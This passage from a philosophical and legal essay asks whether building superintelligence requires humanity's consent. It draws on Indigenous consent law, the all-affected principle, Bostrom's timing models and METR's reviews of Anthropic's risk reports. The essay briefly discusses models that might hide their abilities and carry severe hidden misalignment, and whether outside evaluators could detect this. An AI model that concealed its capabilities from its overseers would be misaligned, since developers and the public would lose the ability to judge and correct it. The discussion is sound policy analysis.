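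A second reply relies on self-determination, which the 1966 covenants recognise as a right of all peoples. In Anaya's account, Indigenous peoples want "to be in control of their own destinies under conditions of equality". A system that made the most important decisions in place of humans would threaten that control more directly than a mine does, for Peruvians and Kenyans as much as for the Saramaka. But a people with its own state usually exercises self-determination through its government, so the reply is a better argument for asking each country's government than for asking the public directly.

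The best reply is that democracy may not protect the public in this case. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States, and China does not choose its national leaders in competitive elections. Most people therefore cannot vote for any government that could stop these companies. They are in much the same position as the Indigenous peoples in Anaya's report, because their interests carry little weight in the political system that makes the decision.

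Munthe (1997) noticed the same problem on a smaller scale in a Swedish article on risk. He wrote that if Swedes and Danes choose to expose themselves to a danger, that is their own affair, but the citizens of the other Baltic states must bear the risk without having a choice. He added that people could raise similar complaints about most decisions on technology.

This reply is weaker for Americans, who can vote for members of Congress who would restrict the companies. If Congress is slow or listens too much to lobbyists, that is a stronger reason to reform Congress than to create a new right to consent. People elsewhere can ask their own governments to negotiate with Washington and Beijing, which gives them some influence, though very little if they live in a small or poor country.

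### The all-affected principle

Some political theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, including people outside the country that makes it. This is called the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) connect it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all", and to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he was uneasy about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

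In 2007 Robert Goodin argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. His chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) explains why people thought that only residents should vote. Neighbours usually deal with each other more often, on more subjects, more deeply and with more certainty than strangers do, so it makes sense for them to decide things together. Goodin thinks these dealings are the reason to decide things together, and that living nearby was only ever a sign of them.

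Goodin asks readers to imagine a closed country, perhaps Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, whose government affected nobody abroad. Giving every resident a vote would have included everyone it affected. Today a state's wars and trade policies affect people on other continents, and Goodin thinks that those with strong enough connections should have a vote too. They might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. For example, a Kenyan could vote on American laws about superintelligence but not on American laws about schools.

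Goodin applies the principle to governments, while other contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend it to companies. Terry Macdonald argues that people living where multinational companies operate may bypass their own governments and help regulate those companies directly, because the governments often serve the companies' interests. The principle would naturally extend to AI companies, since their products reach people in nearly every country.

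Anna Stilz, who also wrote a chapter in Fung and Gray's collection, thinks that being affected is the wrong test for who should have a say. She borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. The woman's answer matters greatly to all four, but none of them should get a vote on it. Stilz also thinks that Harvard University did not owe a say in its admissions policy to the 35,315 applicants it rejected in 2016. In her view, people and organisations may make some decisions alone, as long as they stay within the limits of justice.

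Stilz's examples show that an effect isn't enough to create a right to participate, but they don't show that an AI company may endanger outsiders without asking them. The company might argue that, like the woman who turns down a suitor, it is deciding a matter of its own, namely what research to do. But she only withholds something he had no right to, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system exposes outsiders to harm.

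Stilz also warns that a vote may not protect the people who need protection. In her example, factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians vote together on the factories, the Peruvians can vote to keep the jobs, and the pollution in Bolivia will continue. An international commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might treat the Bolivians more fairly without giving anyone a vote. A world vote on superintelligence could go wrong in the same way if most people expected to gain and a minority expected to suffer.

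One answer is to give people more voting weight on a decision the more it affects their interests relative to other people's. Angell and Huseby examine this rule in *The All Affected Principle*. It is a democratic version of the sliding scale, and it would help the Bolivians. It would change little if the danger were human extinction, because everyone's life would be at stake and their votes would have nearly equal weight.

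A voter can lose however theorists count the votes, so the principle supports giving people outside the countries that host the AI companies some influence, but not giving each person or each people a veto. The Roman maxim sounds more demanding because it requires everyone's approval. Taken literally, it would let any one of eight billion people stop a project that affected them all.

### Consent to risk

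Another argument for consent doesn't depend on democracy. If a driver may not injure a pedestrian without permission, perhaps the driver may not expose the pedestrian to a serious chance of injury without permission either. If people have a right against such risks, those who build a dangerous AI system would need the agreement of everyone it might harm. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff surveyed the philosophical literature on imposing risks in a 2012 article.

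An unlimited right to consent to whatever affects us would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and anyone who cooks may start a fire that spreads to the neighbours. Nobody could ask everyone they might hurt for permission, and a single refusal would be enough to forbid driving.

Philosophers have tried to limit the right in two main ways. One is to require consent only for risks above a threshold, but it is hard to say where the threshold should be, and the example of the ten AI models shows that a series of small risks can all fall below it. The other is to let people impose risks if they compensate anyone whose rights they infringe. Compensation works for a dented car but not for a death, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

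Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, balances people's right not to face a risk of relevant harm from others without sufficient reason against those others' limited right to impose risks. Driving is fairly easy to justify on this view, because the risk from each journey is tiny and most people who bear it also benefit from being able to travel or receive deliveries. With superintelligence, a few thousand people would impose a risk on everyone else, who could not impose a similar one in return.

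The two risks also differ in size. If each of the ten models had a 2 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, each would cause 160 million deaths on average. A threshold could require consent for that risk and still let people drive to work without it. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion would expect only eight deaths from each model, and might see no need for consent. The problem of ordinary life is therefore a reason to have a threshold, but whether superintelligence would fall below it depends on the forecasts.

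The right as Steigleder describes it can also be satisfied without consent if the reasons for the risk are good enough. A company could argue that curing many diseases is reason enough to build superintelligence. But the company expects to profit from building it, so its own judgment can't settle the matter, just as a ministry shouldn't have the last word on whether its dam is worth the loss of the valley. Those who bear the risk can reasonably demand that somebody independent judge the reasons. To show that consent is required, the argument must also claim that no independent judge could be trusted with a decision this serious.

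### Borrowing an Indigenous standard

Extending the consent rule to everyone could weaken it for the peoples who already have it. They gained it by organising over many years. Melissa Williams, another contributor to Fung and Gray's collection, cites the transnational Indigenous movement and the UN Declaration it helped produce as an example of people building political power across borders. A consent rule also requires someone who can give or refuse consent. The Saramaka had clan captains and an association that could speak for them. The world's public has nothing similar for AI, though many people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

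A larger danger of making "affected" the test instead of "Indigenous" is that the all-affected principle could take away the protection the consent rule was meant to provide. The dam would affect the city that needs its electricity as well as the people whose homes it would flood. If 2,000 river people voted against it and a million city residents voted for it, the river people would lose unless each of their votes counted more than 500 times as much as a city resident's.

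Stilz raises a similar worry about the Navajo Nation in the United States. If the Nation decides to teach in Navajo instead of English, textbook companies and English teachers elsewhere will be affected, but she thinks that choice belongs to the Nation alone. She also argues that if a larger democracy forcibly merged the Nation into a wider population, the Nation's members would have no reason to treat that decision as binding, even if it came from a future world democracy that included everyone.

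Any right for the general public should therefore add to Indigenous peoples' rights rather than replace them. Those rights already cover some of what AI companies do. If a government wanted to flood the river people's valley to generate power for an AI company's data centres, it would need their consent to relocate them under the UN Declaration, even if everyone else in the world had agreed to superintelligence.

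## What the top of the scale would require: consent, prohibition or justified override

Even if the graduated rule does protect the general public and superintelligence belongs at the top of the scale, it isn't obvious what the rule would require. It might require builders to get humanity's consent. It might prohibit a project that threatens people's survival, even if they agreed to it. Or it might let a government go ahead without their agreement if the government could justify doing so.

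### Why one refusal cannot be enough

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström introduces his paper on AI risk, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), with the example of a taxi that reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the three passengers, all from one family, whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

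In the taxi, any passenger should be able to refuse, because the three can talk it over in seconds and a refusal inconveniences them very little. The same rule is unworkable in a large group, even when almost everybody agrees. Suppose each person agrees with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that n people all agree is 0.999 to the power of n, which is about 37 per cent for 1,000 people and 0.0045 per cent for 10,000. For eight billion people, the probability has almost 3.5 million zeros after the decimal point.

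People influence each other, so the true chance of unanimity would be higher than if they decided independently. But at 99.9 per cent agreement, eight million people would still refuse on average. If people did decide independently, a 50 per cent chance of unanimity would require each person's chance of refusing to be about one in 11.5 billion.

A rule of individual unanimity would therefore forbid superintelligence however safe it was. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that asking literally everyone would amount to a blanket prohibition, "which even I might say is a bit much", and asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. This is reasonable, but two or three billion people could still have refused. Whether a majority's agreement counts as consent in the *Saramaka* sense depends on whether humanity is one people, whose members may be outvoted, or thousands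 of peoples, each of which can refuse.

### Who could answer for humanity

*Saramaka* required the people's collective consent, not each member's, but humanity has no institutions that could give collective consent on its behalf. The UN General Assembly comes closest, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and many of its members have unelected governments.

Grouping people makes agreement possible, though still difficult. If each of the UN's 193 member states were 99 per cent likely to agree, again independently, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 14 per cent. If 5,000 peoples each had a veto, and each was 99.9 per cent likely to agree, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. Giving another group a veto protects that group but makes unanimous agreement less likely.

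States normally consent to treaties by ratifying them. A government that refuses to ratify a ban on superintelligence remains free to build it, so its refusal protects the builders. A few refusals can also keep a ban from taking effect at all. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and decades later some of them still had not.

The position reverses once a ban is in force. If lifting the ban requires every party's agreement, any one party can keep it in place by refusing. A consent rule for superintelligence therefore needs a prohibition first. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, wants the major countries to sign a treaty against building dangerous AI. He also wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe, self-improving superintelligence.

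A national referendum would give that choice to voters, but only for their own country. If Kenyans voted no, American companies could carry on. Neither the United States nor China has ever held a national referendum, so the voters whose refusal would matter most have no established way to refuse. Governments must also be willing to carry out the result. Ecuador, for example, has been slow to close its Yasuní oil wells after voters chose to end drilling there.

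A refusal by a global assembly, such as the one Landemore and Tang proposed, would bind nobody unless states had promised in advance to respect it.

| Procedure | Who can refuse | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying a treaty that bans superintelligence | Each state | Leaves that state free to build |
| Lifting a ban that requires every party's agreement | Each state that joined | Keeps the ban in place for all parties |
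| National referendum | A majority of one country's voters | Binds that country's government at most |
| Global assembly | A majority of its members, or more if the rules say so | Binds nobody without a prior commitment |

These procedures would work better together. States could ratify a ban, use an assembly to examine any proposal to lift it, and then hold national votes. If every state had to agree, one government could block the project for its own reasons, such as protecting an industry. Switzerland changes its constitution only with a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, and a world vote could similarly require a majority of people and a majority of countries. Then the seven most populous countries, which have about half the world's people, could not decide for everyone else.

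However, the river people could lose both counts. A double majority protects small states, but most Indigenous peoples don't have a state of their own, so they would have no separate power to refuse superintelligence.

A ban needs the participation of the countries where the leading companies are based, and those governments can act before the rest of the world does. Anaya (2013), in *Extractive industries and indigenous peoples*, wrote that states should regulate the harm their mining and oil companies do to Indigenous peoples abroad. He thought there were strong policy reasons to do so, including "simple morality", even if international law did not require it. The same reasons apply to an American or Chinese AI company that endangers people in Peru.

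### Whether consent could be informed

Voters would need to know what they were voting on, but even the developers can't predict what a superintelligence would do. This uncertainty doesn't rule out informed consent. The first people to take a new drug can give informed consent without knowing how it will affect them, if the doctors tell them how little anyone knows. The doctors also begin with low doses, limit the number of volunteers, and let them leave.

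People could consent to superintelligence as volunteers consent to a drug trial if they received an honest account of the uncertainty and could stop the project when it went wrong. The second condition is harder to meet, because a public that has lost control of an AI system can't withdraw the way a volunteer can refuse the next dose. The public would have to vote before it lost control, when the evidence about the finished system would be weakest.

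The companies' risk reports are the nearest thing to an impact assessment for advanced AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that their developers did not intend. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might be better at concealing their abilities than it believed, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If so, tests on today's models provide little evidence about a much more capable one.

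METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

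A weak model may be safe because it can't do much damage even if it is misaligned. A superintelligence would outperform everyone at nearly everything, so there would have to be some other reason to consider it safe. METR's review suggests that nobody yet has a method that could provide one.

The review was also limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

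METR later received much wider access, which helped it learn more than it helped the public learn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish all its safety information because some was commercially sensitive or might help malicious actors. Instead, it would give evaluators employee-like access and let them publish their conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

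People often accept expert conclusions without seeing the evidence. Most patients never read the trial data for their medicines, because a regulator has studied it and can keep a dangerous drug off the market. METR has no comparable power to block a dangerous product. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, that METR has too few staff, and that the two organisations are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees.

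METR has nevertheless published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have misjudged whether its project had crossed a threshold, as ministries do with dams.

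These reviews fall short of the independent prior assessment that *Saramaka* requires, because the developer invites the assessor, decides what the public may read and has usually built the model already. It would be true and useful to tell voters that experts are very uncertain, but no one can yet tell them how large the risk is. If they voted to go ahead, they would be consenting without knowing the odds.

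### Would any consent be enough?

If the survival limit protected everyone, a project certain to cause human extinction would be unlawful even if the world voted for it. The harder cases are projects that might end a way of life while people survive, and projects that risk extinction without making it certain.

Dickens thinks that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, even if engineers made it follow instructions. The most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could change this, and people would then keep their civil liberties only if whoever controlled it let them. Similarly, if the river people could go on fishing after the dam was built only while the dam company chose to release enough water, they would no longer decide how they live, even though they still had fish to eat.

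Because survival as a people means more than physical survival, a permanent loss of self-government could plausibly breach the limit. Even the billions of people who already live under governments they can't vote out could suffer this loss. Those governments can fall, and often have, but a ruler with a superintelligence might never be removed.

The limit might still allow some ways of building superintelligence. Dickens describes a gradual plan in which everyone receives a personal AI system, developers improve it slightly, and everyone receives the new version before developers improve it again. No version would be strong enough to defeat all the earlier ones together, so a developer that kept one for itself couldn't win. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of avoiding the danger that a developer keeps its system for itself, and thinks the plan would need an international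 agreement anyway.

#### How likely must the harm be?

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not say how probable the end of a people must be before the limit applies. It would be unreasonable to apply the limit at any probability, however small, because the government could then never build the gravel road, since a road worker might bring a deadly disease into the valley. Requiring certainty would also be unreasonable, because the government could then approve a waste reservoir with a one-in-three chance of making the valley uninhabitable.

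European human rights law takes a middle course with another absolute rule, the ban on torture. A state may not deport someone who faces a "real risk" of torture abroad, whatever the benefits of deportation, but a lesser risk doesn't bar it. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights refused to weigh the risk of torture against the danger Saadi might pose if he stayed. It also rejected an argument that torture should have to be more likely than not to block the deportation of someone who threatened national security.

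On this approach, building superintelligence would be forbidden if it carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but not if the chance were one in a billion. No court has set a threshold between the two. The estimates are also disputed, but doubt about the size of a risk isn't a reason to ignore it. The Inter-American Court has required Ecuador to protect the peoples who live in isolation in Yasuní even where the science is uncertain. The best version of the limit would therefore prohibit superintelligence, even if the public wanted it, until somebody showed that no real risk to survival remained.

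#### Accepting a risk for people not yet born

Protecting a generation from a risk of human extinction may be justified even if it has chosen to take that risk, because it would be choosing for everyone who might live later. If the river people decided to leave the valley and live in the city, by contrast, they would be choosing mostly for themselves and their children.

Canadian law already restricts what a people can choose for its descendants. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that Aboriginal title belongs to future generations as well as the present one, so the group may not develop its land in a way that would substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefit. The restriction isn't complete, because the group may agree to some permanent changes and may surrender the land to the Crown. But it shows that a legal system can respect collective consent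 and still forbid some choices even when the group agrees to them.

Some philosophers would answer that extinction wrongs nobody in the future, because nobody would then exist to be wronged. Even if that is right, it doesn't apply to people who already exist, including more than two billion children who can't vote. Nor does it apply to a permanent loss of self-government, because descendants would exist and would live under an arrangement they never chose and could not undo. The argument from future generations is therefore harder to dispute when the danger is lasting domination than when it is extinction.

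Every generation makes choices that its descendants can't reverse, such as draining a sea or burning a coalfield. But most of these choices leave later people able to govern themselves and respond to the consequences. The survival limit would apply only to projects that threatened to take away that ability.

### Medical benefit as a reason to go ahead

Someone who rejects an absolute limit could still argue for a justified override. Of Anaya's three tests, the purpose test is the easiest to pass. The state's objective must be "motivated by concern for the human rights of others", and saving the lives of people with cancer qualifies.

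The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, has set out the medical case in most detail. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Doing nothing is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

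His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If launching superintelligence immediately would kill everyone with probability x, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the same method would give a cut-off of 33 per cent.

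#### The cost of waiting

Launching now and never launching are rarely the only options, so Bostrom also asks how long it's worth waiting for safer systems. In his basic timing model, each person's yearly chance of dying is constant, and safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting is worthwhile in this model as long as another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying during that year.

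For example, suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his formula, it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 5 per cent, to wait about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent, and to wait a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. Whenever waiting is best at this rate of progress, the wait should end once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, because another year would then remove only roughly 2 percentage points of risk, which no longer outweighs the deaths during that year.

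This result depends heavily on an unrealistic death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, the model assumes that one in 40 dies every year, or 200 million people. The real figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, because most people alive now will die decades from now. With the real rate, the formula gives a wait of nearly 20 years in the last example, instead of nine, and a risk at launch of about 6 per cent. This overcorrects slightly, because death rates would rise as today's population aged. Bostrom's general point still holds, because people would die during the wait, but the basic model exaggerates how many would die in the early years.

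His more detailed models account for people caring less about distant benefits, for better lives after a successful launch, and for safety tests. In these models, it is often best to move quickly until a system is ready, then pause for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A pause at that stage could give the public time to vote, but the consent rule would require the vote before anyone builds superintelligence. Voters would be choosing whether to deploy an existing system that a thief or a rival government might want. Bostrom's advice therefore allows for a vote on how to use superintelligence but not on whether to build it.

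#### What the surgery analogy leaves out

A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would add years to her life. In the discussion under a forum version of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected on these grounds that the paper's surgical analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and has a social planner make the decision. Häggström likewise wrote that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and that the omission suggests an elitist mindset.

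The choice that maximises people's life expectancy can be very different from the one they would prefer. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey, and a terminally ill patient might answer differently from a healthy student. But people plainly care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, including whether their grandchildren will have a world to live in.

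Bostrom replied in the forum discussion that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only the interests of existing people, but that such a view may be part of a more plausible one. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Philosophers often study one consideration at a time, and he is entitled to do so, but a government couldn't cite his calculation as a complete justification for an override.

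Commenters also thought he had left out some outcomes. In the simple model, everyone either dies or lives for a very long time. One commenter argued that a small group might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Another replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. That removes the economic motive, but some people enjoy dominating others. Any real chance of permanent servitude lowers the risk that a self-interested person should accept.

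#### Whether medicine needs superintelligence

Curing disease is a valid purpose, so the case for an override depends on whether superintelligence is necessary to achieve it. A builder would have to show that less dangerous medical research, perhaps with specialised AI, could not achieve much the same benefit.

Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry no more risk of death for them than waiting less than ten years does today. But he points out that progress against ageing has been slow. That is fair, but slow progress by ordinary means does not prove that only superintelligence would be faster, which the builder has the burden of proving.

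Proportionality raises a further problem because the people who would gain most would not bear the risk alone. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have more to lose. This is a strong reason to include hospital patients and people in poor countries in a vote, but a weaker reason to skip the vote, since many of them may not want anyone to risk their families' lives on their behalf.

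### What it would cost to ask

If a world vote delayed superintelligence by two years, about 124 million people would die in the meantime, at the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day. That figure is an upper limit on the lives the delay could lose, because superintelligence could not prevent every death from its first day. New treatments have to reach patients, and Bostrom himself expects clinical trials and distribution to slow the medical benefits of systems just short of AGI.

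The same arithmetic can also support asking for consent. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. If two years of public examination and safety research lowered the risk by more than about 1.6 points, they would on average save more lives than were lost to the delay. Governments could prepare the vote while research on safety and ordinary medicine continued, so the delay might be much shorter than two years.

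Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, and enforcing the pause might require oppressive surveillance. If computer hardware kept improving, progress could be dangerously sudden once the pause ended. He is particularly worried that an international ban would become permanent, because no country would be left where development could continue. Even if nobody conspired to prevent development, each new group of healthy decision-makers might prefer to wait a few more decades.

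These are reasons to design a consent rule carefully. States could set a date for each new vote, so that a refusal would expire unless people renewed it, and could give inspectors access to military as well as civilian data centres. These measures would reduce the danger of permanent prohibition and secret work, though inspections might make the surveillance problem worse. The risks of a pause also have to be compared with the risks of going without one, which include secrecy and concentrated power.

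### Rivalry between states and companies

A government might say that it has no time to seek consent because a hostile state will build superintelligence first. Protecting the population from a foreign power is as serious a purpose as curing disease. But to justify building as necessary, the government would have to show that it could not get its rival to stop and that building first would make people safer.

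Suppose a rival is certain to build a system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a more careful government could build one first with a 10 per cent chance. If building first stops the rival, the total risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If the rival builds anyway and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 28 per cent. The argument from rivalry therefore depends on whether the government that builds first would stop its rival, and planning to do that by force would add a risk of war.

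Both sides can make the same argument, each citing the other as its reason for building. A government that has never made a serious offer to stop can't prove that stopping was impossible. Its case is much stronger if it has offered verified limits and the other side has refused. Even then, it would have to explain why it couldn't ask its own voters for consent, since democracies have held elections during wars.

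Amodei makes a milder version of the argument for Anthropic. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he defends the company's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer raises standards for the whole industry. He says this works far better if that developer is at the frontier. Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law SB 53, which he cites, is some evidence that a leading company can use its position to raise standards. But the strategy justifies keeping up with other companies, and it would lose its purpose if all of them had to stop together.

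Under Anaya's test, whether an override is proportionate also depends on how well the government consulted people and reduced the harm. A government that had consulted widely, required independent safety tests and tried to negotiate a pause would have a better case than one that had let its companies race. It would still need an impartial judge. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a catastrophic risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more. If so, builders who hope to live long enough to benefit may sincerely approve a risk that is too high for everyone else.
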